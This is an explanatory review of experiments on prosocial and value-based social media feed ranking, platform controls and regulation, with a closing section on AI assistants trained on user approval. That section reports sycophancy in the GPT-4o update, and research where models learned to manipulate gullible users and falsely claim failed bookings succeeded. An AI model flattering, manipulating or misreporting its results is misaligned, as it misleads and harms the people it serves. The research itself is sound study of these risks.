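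- Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, matched to what the person has been reading, until they make up at most 15% of the feed.

The study lasted six months, but nobody's feed changed for at least the first two weeks, and three of the rankers did not start until October. By the final survey in January, people had been using the altered feeds for roughly three to four months. That is still far longer than a week and probably long enough for any novelty to wear off.

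On average, the rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from each. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, typically about 40 degrees, fell by about 1.5 degrees. That change alone was not significant at the usual 5% level, although the change in the whole index was. The index was one of ten primary outcomes, and its change would not have been significant after the simplest correction for testing that many, so the finding is plausible but not secure.

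A smaller gap also isn't necessarily an improvement, since affective polarization would disappear if everyone came to dislike both parties equally. Challenge participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, and neither change was significant separately. Stray and colleagues compare the Challenge's 1.5 degrees directly with the 2.11 degrees found by Piccardi and colleagues, but the 2.11 figure measures only warmth towards the other party, not the gap between parties.

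The table shows the effect of each ranker. Polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks a significant effect (p < 0.05).

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
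| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Only two rankers reduced polarization significantly, but all five estimates were reductions. The results do not show that adding news works better than diverse approval. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart.

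The researchers measured people's experience by asking whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. The answers were slightly worse with the new rankers, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. News can be depressing, and surprising political posts can be unpleasant to read. Both rankers also showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. The team says it did not really test the rankers on users before launch, so a more careful version might avoid some of the decline. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without clearly worsening people's experience, which suggests that reducing polarization doesn't have to make the platforms worse to use.

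The rankers had no significant average effect on well-being, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other side, or knowledge of the news. Add News was designed to increase knowledge, but it did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The estimate for well-being was fairly precise (−0.003, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.03), so the rankers can't have improved these people's well-being much on average. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

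The paper reports that, averaged over all five rankers, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These figures are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone, and the similarity is unexplained. A simple average of the five separate effects on X would be only about 0.13 minutes. The separate results are safer to rely on. Four of the rankers seem to have increased time on X, while Diverse Approval reduced it by half a minute. Across the three platforms combined, only Diverse Approval had a significant effect, reducing time spent by 0.30 minutes a day.

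### A few minutes a day

The extension could change only what people saw on their computers. Participants used the three platforms on their computers for an average of about nine minutes a day, while half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. For many of them, the rankers probably affected a tenth or less of what they saw. This may partly explain why the most similar ranker in the Challenge had an effect of 0.042 standard deviations, while moving hostile posts down had an effect of 0.25 in the experiments by Jia and colleagues.

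The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted these rankers for everyone. The rankers would also cover phones, people who became less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. These are good reasons, but nobody has tested them at this scale. Creators might also learn to game the classifiers, as they might with any value label.

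Depolarization projects outside social media have had bigger effects at first. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that such efforts, mostly one-off exercises, reduced polarization by an average of 5.4 points. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, those effects wear off, while a platform can keep a new ranking running indefinitely. But the Challenge did not follow anyone for several years, so it did not test whether people keep feeling warmer after using a feed for that long.

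The participants were also a small and unusual group. More than 250,000 people started the screening questionnaire, which admitted only those who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Of those who passed, 17,095 installed the extension. The main sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

Losing so many people does not seem to have made the comparison between the groups unfair. Nobody's feed changed in the first two weeks, so the rankers cannot have driven away the people who left in the first week. After that, people with altered feeds were about as likely to answer the later surveys as people in the control group. It is less clear whether the results apply to anyone else, because people willing to keep a research extension on their computer for months may be unusually patient with a feed they like a little less.

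It is also unclear how far the results depend on X. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X during the baseline period, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. When they excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the fall stayed at 0.027. The first exclusion removed about half the sample, so the smaller estimate could easily be noise, but it is a reason not to assume the same effect for someone who uses only Facebook.

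### Switching X's ranking on and off

Researchers can also study a feed's influence by turning its ranking off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed.

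Turning the algorithm on had political effects. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans tended to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and had a less favourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of this change.

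Turning the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one held much the same political views as those who stayed. The algorithm had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and some had followed those accounts, so the posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is why the effects persisted. In the limited data they had on individual feeds, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

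The difference between turning the algorithm on and off may also reflect who had originally chosen each feed, since people who had sought out the chronological feed might react more strongly to a change. The researchers found that age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the difference, but they couldn't rule out personality. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% compared with 20.9%), and about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The researchers' checks suggest that neither the dropouts nor the participants who strayed from their assigned feed account for the results.

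Neither switch changed affective polarization or well-being. A trial that measured only hostility between the parties would therefore have missed the shift in opinion, and the same could happen in a trial of a feed designed to be prosocial. Challenging Stereotypes, for example, shows people politicians who depart from their party's usual position, which could change people's views on immigration or abortion without changing how they feel about the other party.

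The results also suggest that returning to a chronological feed is a weak remedy, because the feed still includes accounts people started following under the old ranking. Users in a short trial of a value-based feed also still follow those accounts, so the trial may miss effects that build up as people follow different ones.

### Beliefs about what others think

Piccardi and colleagues and the Challenge team mainly wanted people to dislike each other less, while Brady and colleagues looked at what people on Bluesky believed their peers would accept. An online summary of their paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, describes a trial with 2,000 American partisans in late 2024. For eight weeks, each participant used one of three feeds that the researchers had built. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest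 posts first, and the third gave less weight to extreme political users, limited people who post constantly, and favoured constructive posts over toxic ones.

The engagement feed contained 13–17% more toxic content than the chronological one and, after the election, up to 79% more moral outrage. Its users were less accurate, by about 5 points on the survey's scale, at judging what their peers considered acceptable in political discussion. After the election, they also thought the two sides disliked each other more. The feed that gave extreme users less weight contained 6–7% less emotional, moralised and group-against-group content than the engagement feed, and its users were more accurate about their peers. They enjoyed Bluesky at least as much as before.

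To the researchers' surprise, however, participants underestimated how much toxic political content their peers would tolerate. Correcting that mistake could make people more cynical about one another or more willing to post such content themselves.

The feed did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties, but the trial could have missed a smaller effect because Brady and colleagues designed it to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, about seven times the average effect in the Challenge. The trial also adds to the evidence that individual choices affect other people. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. A feed that learns from engagement could let a few people's habits shape what everyone else reads.

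Jason Burton and colleagues tested another possible shared value, the accuracy of people's beliefs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the experiment, which ran online but not on a real platform. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics, including forecasts of future events. A new group of 1,000 then gave their views on the topics, read feeds of three posts, and gave their views again.

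To imitate a personalised engagement feed, the researchers showed some of these people posts that their own political side had approved of. Others saw posts that both sides had approved of (bridging) or posts that the researchers expected to make the group's judgements more accurate (intelligence-based ranking). The rest saw random posts or those with the most reactions of any kind. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. Intelligence-based ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement ranking did.

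This suggests that bridging and accuracy are separate goals. Three posts are a very small sample, though, and a real platform would usually have to rank forecasts before anyone knew which were right.

The personalised engagement feed left people more polarized and less accurately informed than any other feed, but its readers rated it more insightful. A platform that chose between these feeds using readers' ratings of insight could easily have picked the one that left them worst informed.

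## Who runs the feed: platforms, outside tools and the law

Most of the alternative feeds described so far ran only as part of a study. For Ruth to use one every night, somebody has to offer it, keep it running and pay for it. The large platforms could do this most easily, since they already have her list of friends, her viewing history and the posts. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has begun letting people say what they want in their feeds, though mostly by topic.

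### What people can ask a platform for

| Control | What a user can ask for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | More or less of particular topics | The user can edit the list of topics |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | More or less of something, in a public post | Temporary |
| Your Algo (Threads) | The same, in private | One day to one week |
| Your Algorithm and post feedback (Facebook) | Topics, or a request in the user's own words | Starts in the same session, with no stated end |

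Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the first of these. Instagram uses AI to infer a list of topics from a user's activity in the app, and the user can add or remove topics. The tool began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, and reached the main feed in June 2026. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a post that month that the company was also working on letting users request particular people, moods and types of content (reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide).

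Some common wishes don't fit a list of topics. For example, Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. That is a large omission, judging by *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR of the top four posts in people's feeds on five platforms. Only 18% of those posts came from someone the user knew, while 29% came from adverts and brands.

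Threads users began addressing posts to the "Threads algo" as a joke, and in December 2025 Meta announced a test in which such posts would change the feed. *How to train your algorithm* (Leech, 2026) quotes the head of Threads as saying that the requests are temporary and that other people can see and repost them. Someone who wants to see less news about a relative's illness might not want to ask for that publicly. According to The Indian Express, the later Your Algo feature lets people make requests privately and choose how long each one lasts.

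Facebook's controls allow the most detail. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), published in October, says that people who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" may get a follow-up question to answer in their own words. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, a distinction that a list of topics would miss. Facebook combines these requests with what it has learned from engagement, so if Ruth asks for less gossip, it weighs her request against her months of watching it. Meta does not say how much each counts.

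Lindsey Gamble, who writes a newsletter about social media, lists YouTube, X, TikTok and Pinterest among the platforms that offer or are testing ways to steer recommendations.

None of Meta's tools prompts users for their values. Ruth could type that she wants posts about people caring for one another, and Facebook's language model would presumably interpret that somehow, but Meta's examples all concern interests. The time limits on Threads also suit moods better than values. If Ruth wanted less gossip there for a year, she would have to repeat the request 52 times. Expiry is still useful, because a request made during a football tournament or a bad week shouldn't shape a feed for years. A platform could handle both cases by asking users, before a request expires, whether to keep it.

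### Do the controls change anything?

Meta appears to have published no measurement of how much these requests change a feed. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" to her topics, and the first clip she later saw was labeled "snowboarding", although it showed freestyle skiing. The change seemed quick, but one clip is weak evidence, since she couldn't know what Instagram would have shown her otherwise.

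Meta could find out with little effort by applying half of all new requests immediately, chosen at random, and delaying the other half by two days. Comparing the two groups' feeds over those two days would show how much a request for less gossip reduces gossip. Asking both groups whether their visits had been worthwhile would show whether people whose requests were applied immediately were happier with the result, at least for a couple of days.

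The effect also depends on how many people make requests. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that hardly anyone will, because people want convenience and expect an app to work out their interests. The article gives no usage figures, but its prediction fits the small Compass study, in which people whose controls were on a separate page hardly ever refined their requests. Instagram seems aware of the problem. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes prototypes that open the controls when someone pulls down on the feed or swipes up on a Reel.

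### Going around the platform

Bluesky lets outsiders rank posts through custom feeds. The builder's own server sends Bluesky a list of posts, and Bluesky displays them in the app. The builder can search all of Bluesky's public posts, so a careful explainer that a platform's candidate generation would have dropped can still reach the top of the feed. Builders can rank by any objective, including a specification from an interview. But they have to pay for collecting and labelling posts, and the feed can only contain what people post on Bluesky. If Ruth's sister is on Instagram, a Bluesky feed can't show Ruth her sister's messages or photos from there.

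A browser extension works on the services where people's friends already are, and researchers can build one without the company's help. But it is mostly limited to posts the platform has chosen, and the extensions in the field experiments didn't work on phones, so they wouldn't change Ruth's late-night feed. A platform can also break an extension by redesigning its pages, or block it.

The remaining option is to build a new service. IPPR wants the BBC and European public service broadcasters to lead a social media platform that doesn't depend on profit. This would remove the pressure to sell advertising, but someone would still have to decide whose idea of public value the feed should serve, and new users wouldn't find their friends there at first.

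*Design Sketches* (January 2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes in more detail a possible recommender that aims for people's long-term endorsement. Forethought wants feeds that are engaging in the moment and that people are still glad to have viewed weeks later. The system would gather posts and articles from many sources, paying for access where necessary, which partly solves the problem of starting with an empty platform.

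To choose among them, it would combine several kinds of evidence about the user:

- what they are naturally drawn to
- what they rate as worthwhile a few days later
- which posts led them to other things they valued, and which led to things that felt empty
- when they would have preferred to do something else, such as take a nap
- what they say in occasional longer interviews

The user could also ask for what they want at the moment, such as something light but not mindless. Forethought combines sources because each can correct the others. If Ruth tells an interviewer that she wants documentaries, but three days later rates gossip as worthwhile and never mentions the documentaries she watched, there is reason to doubt what she said in the interview. This system can also suggest a nap, whereas every other feed in this account can only rank posts against other posts.

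Forethought thinks a basic version is possible now, though today's models may not be reliable enough to do the whole job well. It worries more about data, because a good system needs many delayed ratings and people have little reason to supply them until the system is good. It suggests starting with people who want the product enough to tolerate a clumsy version, and using a few thorough interviews to learn how ordinary data predicts endorsement. Relying on interviews has the same weakness as platform surveys, since people who are never interviewed get a feed based on those who are.

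The sketch includes an optional feature that recognises the user's emotional state. It could detect when Ruth is too tired for a documentary, but a less scrupulous operator could use it to learn when she is easiest to keep watching. Forethought acknowledges that tools closely related to its own could constrain or manipulate people. Nobody has yet built and tested the recommender it describes.

### Whether a better feed pays

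A platform funded by advertising can show more adverts to someone who stays longer. IPPR argues that this gives companies a clear commercial incentive to maximise time spent, and Forethought argues much the same. When Gauthier and colleagues switched people from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one, engagement rose, which supports part of this argument. A company that gave up this kind of ranking altogether would probably see people use its platform less, at least at first.

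Mosseri argues that platforms can also benefit from giving people control, which he calls "in our best interest as a business". He attributes some of people's unease about social media to the sense that the experience happens to them. A platform that eased this feeling might keep its users for longer, even if they spent less time on it each day.

Suppose a new feed reduces daily viewing by 10%, but also cuts the share of users who quit each month from 5% to 4%. The average user then stays for 1/0.04 = 25 months instead of 1/0.05 = 20. Measured in months of viewing at the old daily rate, each user is worth

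0.9 × 25 = 22.5, compared with 1 × 20 = 20

The new feed therefore brings in 12.5% more viewing per user, and more advertising revenue if each hour earns the same. But a company that tested it for a month would see viewing drop by nearly a tenth, while only one more user in a hundred stayed. Monthly viewing would take about ten months to catch up with the old feed, and total viewing would take more than two years. A manager who had to decide after a few weeks would probably cancel the new feed, even though it was better for both the user and the company.

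We can't tell from published results whether real feeds work like this. The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge only slightly changed the time people spent on each platform, which suggests that a company could adopt some gentler rankers at little cost. But this is little evidence about feeds ranked by an individual's own values, which nobody has tested over a period of months. Kuaishou's gain in retention was tiny and covered only a week.

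Charging users a subscription would weaken the link between a platform's revenue and viewing time, because a subscriber who watches for ten minutes pays as much as one who watches for an hour. Khambatta and colleagues found people slightly more willing to pay for recommendations fitted to their ideal preferences, but only hypothetically and only about two dollars a month.

Forethought expects better feeds to have an advantage because people should prefer them on reflection, and it thinks big platforms would change if they began losing their audience. But people seldom reflect before opening an app. Someone might happily subscribe to a better feed on a Sunday afternoon and still open the old app late on Tuesday night. New services would do best to ask for commitment when people are thinking ahead, for example by selling an annual subscription or offering to hide the old app after 10 p.m. They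 also need to be good enough late at night that users don't go back to the old app.

### Heavy users want something different

YouGov's poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, however, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones.

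Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which appears to cover the same poll, suggests that heavy users may have grown to like the algorithm. Another possibility is that people who already liked it use social media more. Age could explain part of the difference, since Sky TG24 reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, and YouGov finds elsewhere that heavy users tend to be younger. Comparing heavy and light users of the same age would help separate these explanations.

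A platform that judges its feed by total time spent will give more weight to heavy users, who tend to like the algorithm more. YouGov classes 28% of American social media users as heavy users. If each spends four times as long on a platform as other users do, together they account for about 61% of the time spent there. They are also slightly more likely than light users to discover products through adverts on social media or websites (47% compared with 40%), which gives an advertising business another reason to please them.

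A single choice of feed for everyone would therefore disappoint many people. In an earlier YouGov poll, 76% said it was a good idea for platforms to show posts chronologically, and 48% said the same of ordering them algorithmically. The two figures total 124%, so at least 24% approved of both. A platform can't tell what people value just from how they want posts sorted.

### What the law requires

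The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, deals with recommender systems in two articles. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which main factors determine what users see, why those factors matter, and how users can change them. It does not require a platform to offer more than one way of ordering posts, but if a platform does, it must let users switch at any time from the part of the app where the posts appear.

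Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's preferences, interests or behaviour. A chronological list of posts from followed accounts can meet this requirement, and the platform may keep the profiled feed as the default.

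A feed ranked by Ruth's stored values would probably count as profiling. A platform could still offer her one, but it would need a separate feed without profiling to comply with Article 38. Her answers might also reveal her politics or religion, which EU data protection law protects more strictly than her taste in videos.

Australia's government has proposed something similar, though reports differ on the details. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *A growing number of people think social media harms democracy*, describes rules that would let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes a switch to chronological feeds by default. The difference could matter a lot, because users who never change their settings would keep the algorithm under an opt-out but lose it under a chronological default. Many of the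 people who tell pollsters they prefer chronological order might never opt out.

American social media laws mostly concern children. More than a dozen states regulate minors' access to social media, but Congress has passed no law to protect children there, according to an August Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in five Americans favour stronger oversight of social media companies*. NetChoice, a trade group whose backers include Meta and TikTok, has sued to block laws that make apps verify ages, arguing that they violate free speech.

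Two state laws from 2024, California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, restrict ranking directly by forbidding platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Roughly, both laws call a feed addictive if it uses information about the user or their device to select or order other people's posts, whether or not anyone finds the feed hard to put down. Both allow some exceptions. New York's rule takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the details.

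On a plain reading, a feed built on a sixteen-year-old's considered values would therefore be "addictive", while a chronological feed full of upsetting posts would not. Both laws exempt ranking based on information that the platform does not keep linked to the user and that is not about what they previously watched or clicked. A one-off request for posts about exam revision might qualify, but a stored value profile almost certainly would not.

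None of these laws requires a platform to learn what its users value. The European and Australian rules let people opt out of personalised ranking, and the two American laws let parents decide whether their children get it. These rules are easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a chronological option exists far more easily than whether a company has understood what a user values. They also avoid forcing platforms to collect more intimate data. IPPR would go further and require platforms to promote public interest content, but that would build a regulator's values into the feed without asking users about theirs.

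A more modest rule could require large platforms to ask a random sample of users whether their visits were worth the time, and to publish the answers for each feed they offer. Ruth wouldn't have to share a profile, and the company could still rank posts as it liked. Regulators would have to set the questions and the sampling, so that platforms couldn't choose wording that made them look good.

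## Why user approval is a weak guide for AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write answers instead of ranking posts, but the companies that build them still have to decide which answers are good. Much of their evidence comes from what users approve of at the time, which is a lot like a feed's engagement data.

| On a feed | In an assistant |
|---|---|
| Like | Thumbs-up |
| "See less often" | Thumbs-down |
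| Return visits | Return visits |
| Viewing time | Number and length of conversations |
| Rating given the next day | Later message about how the advice turned out |

A thumbs-up may reflect a user's opinion slightly more accurately than a like, because people sometimes like a post to please the friend who wrote it. But a feed can only choose among existing posts, while training can push an assistant towards whatever wording users approve of.

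### How approval trains a language model

A company first trains a language model to predict text from a large collection of writing. It then trains the model on examples of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages for ChatGPT.

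One way to get a reward signal is to have people compare answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. The preference model does the same job as a feed's survey model. A company can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly as the reward signal.

OpenAI has to weight several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Suppose Ruth, the nurse, cancelled her sister's birthday dinner an hour beforehand because she was exhausted, and asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong. One answer reassures her, while the other sympathises but says her sister deserves an apology. The scores here are invented.

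| | Main reward | Predicted approval | Total with 20% on approval | Total with 50% on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Candid answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

When approval has more than a third of the weight, training favours the reassuring answer, even though the main reward is still higher for the candid one. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which means affirming what a user says or implies even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgement.

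*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on people's preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones. For example, four of ten possible answers might flatter Ruth. If three of the five highest-rated answers flatter her, training towards those five pushes the share of flattery from 40% towards 60%. If only two of the five do, the share stays at 40%.

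In real preference data, people seem to favour flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of data collected by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The analysis found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and that people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

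Sycophancy also has sources other than user approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in several model families. Emotional validation and reluctance to give direct advice rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in every family, while the later preference stages added little or nothing. Approval could still matter indirectly, since some of the example answers used in fine-tuning may come from older assistants already trained on it, but the measurements can't show whether this happened. They do suggest that removing thumbs-up data from the last stage would not be enough to stop an assistant from flattering users.

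### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

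User feedback therefore likely contributed, but it has not been shown to be the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks also failed. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage all looked good. But the update had trained the model partly on users' ratings, so better ratings were weak evidence that it was a better assistant. Platforms have the same problem when they judge a feed by the same survey they used to build it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and has since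 said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

### What users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harms than flattery about a birthday dinner. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for any that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They use "values" in Schwartz's sense. Because it is rarely clear from a transcript what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for this kind of disempowerment, not whether it happened.

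Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude mostly validated what people already suspected and seldom invented anything. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude itself classified the conversations, and its labels were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, though that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

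The researchers then examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern held across subjects. Users apparently liked responses that called their partner toxic or told them exactly what to text back.

Ratings were much lower where later messages suggested that the person had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. In the December conversations, for instance, some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them.

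Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the two sets of ratings come largely from different conversations. Sharma and colleagues did not follow anyone from approval to regret, so these results do not show that people changed their minds. The low ratings are also partly a result of how the cases were selected, because signs of regret helped to identify them. People choose whether to rate a conversation, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

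By contrast, when people appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings stayed above average, and most of those whose messages the researchers examined kept believing it. A company that asked for ratings again a month later could find out which advice people had come to regret, but it might still get a thumbs-up for mistakes they had not discovered.

Preference models may do somewhat better than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. Any bias in the model should have become clearer as selection grew stronger, but disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common. This model therefore did not reward disempowering answers the way users' ratings seemed to, but it did not filter them out either.

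### Agreement and judgement

Researchers have to assign sycophancy at random to find out how it affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the other half talked to one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

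| Measure (1 to 7) | Agreeing chatbot compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeing chatbot more. The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on judgement were larger. In one, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People rated the supposed AI lower, but it swayed them just as much, so trusting a source less evidently doesn't protect people from its flattery.

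The experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. The disapproving chatbot may have made people feel worse about themselves than they should have, and some of the preference for the approving one may be a dislike of being scolded. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a person who felt more in the right wasn't necessarily mistaken. The study also measured intentions after one session, not whether anybody apologised.

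A newer experiment fills part of that gap. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but they felt they had learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The default model's effects were close to those of the validating one. Enjoyment and the feeling of having learned something are both user ratings, but here they favoured different chatbots.

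It's less clear how sycophantic current assistants are. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models took the user's side in 51% of Reddit disputes where the community had blamed that person, but they tested the models in 2025, according to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told a more recent version of ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it partly agreed. When she claimed the opposite in a new chat, it answered "Broadly, yes". However, it qualified both answers, and five informal tests like these are only anecdotal evidence.

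### What a stronger push for approval could do

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had trained small language models only on simulated users' ratings. The simulated users sought therapy, asked for political opinions, wanted advice on risky choices or tried to book travel. The models quickly learned to encourage harmful habits, agree with extreme opinions and claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

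In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave such encouragement only to them, while treating everyone else properly. An average across all users could easily miss this behaviour. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

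Other language models supplied the ratings, and the descriptions made it almost explicit who was gullible, so this showed only what could happen. Evidence from real use has since confirmed the milder part, that approval and good advice can diverge, but it hasn't shown a deployed assistant learning to single out vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with more vulnerable users, but those users may have asked for reassurance or instructions more often.

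### What providers gain from approval

Williams and colleagues say companies have reason to train on thumbs ratings because the ratings cost them nothing and satisfied users come back. Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt an assistant and keep using it. They infer this from what participants said about using a chatbot again, not from any company's revenue or decisions.

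The incentives probably vary with what people use an assistant for. About 40% of the Claude conversations in the December sample concerned software development, where flattery doesn't make up for a program that crashes. How the provider makes money should matter too. A provider that sold adverts alongside the answers would gain from longer conversations, as a social media feed does, while one that charged a flat subscription would have to pay for the extra computing. None of these studies compared assistants funded in different ways. OpenAI quickly withdrew its update, which shows that a company can also have reasons to act against flattery, but positive user tests had first persuaded it to launch the update.

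Reducing sycophancy can take little effort. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to merely agree led to 73.8% fewer answers that went along with delusions. But a company might hesitate to use such an instruction if users then rated its assistant lower.

### Where approval is informative

User ratings are still worth using. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and for many tasks the user is the best judge available. Williams and colleagues list reasons feedback misleads: people like validation, they rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything the assistant did. An immediate rating and a later one should mostly agree when none of these applies.

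| Task | What the user can judge at once | Would a later rating agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten an email | Nearly everything | Almost always |
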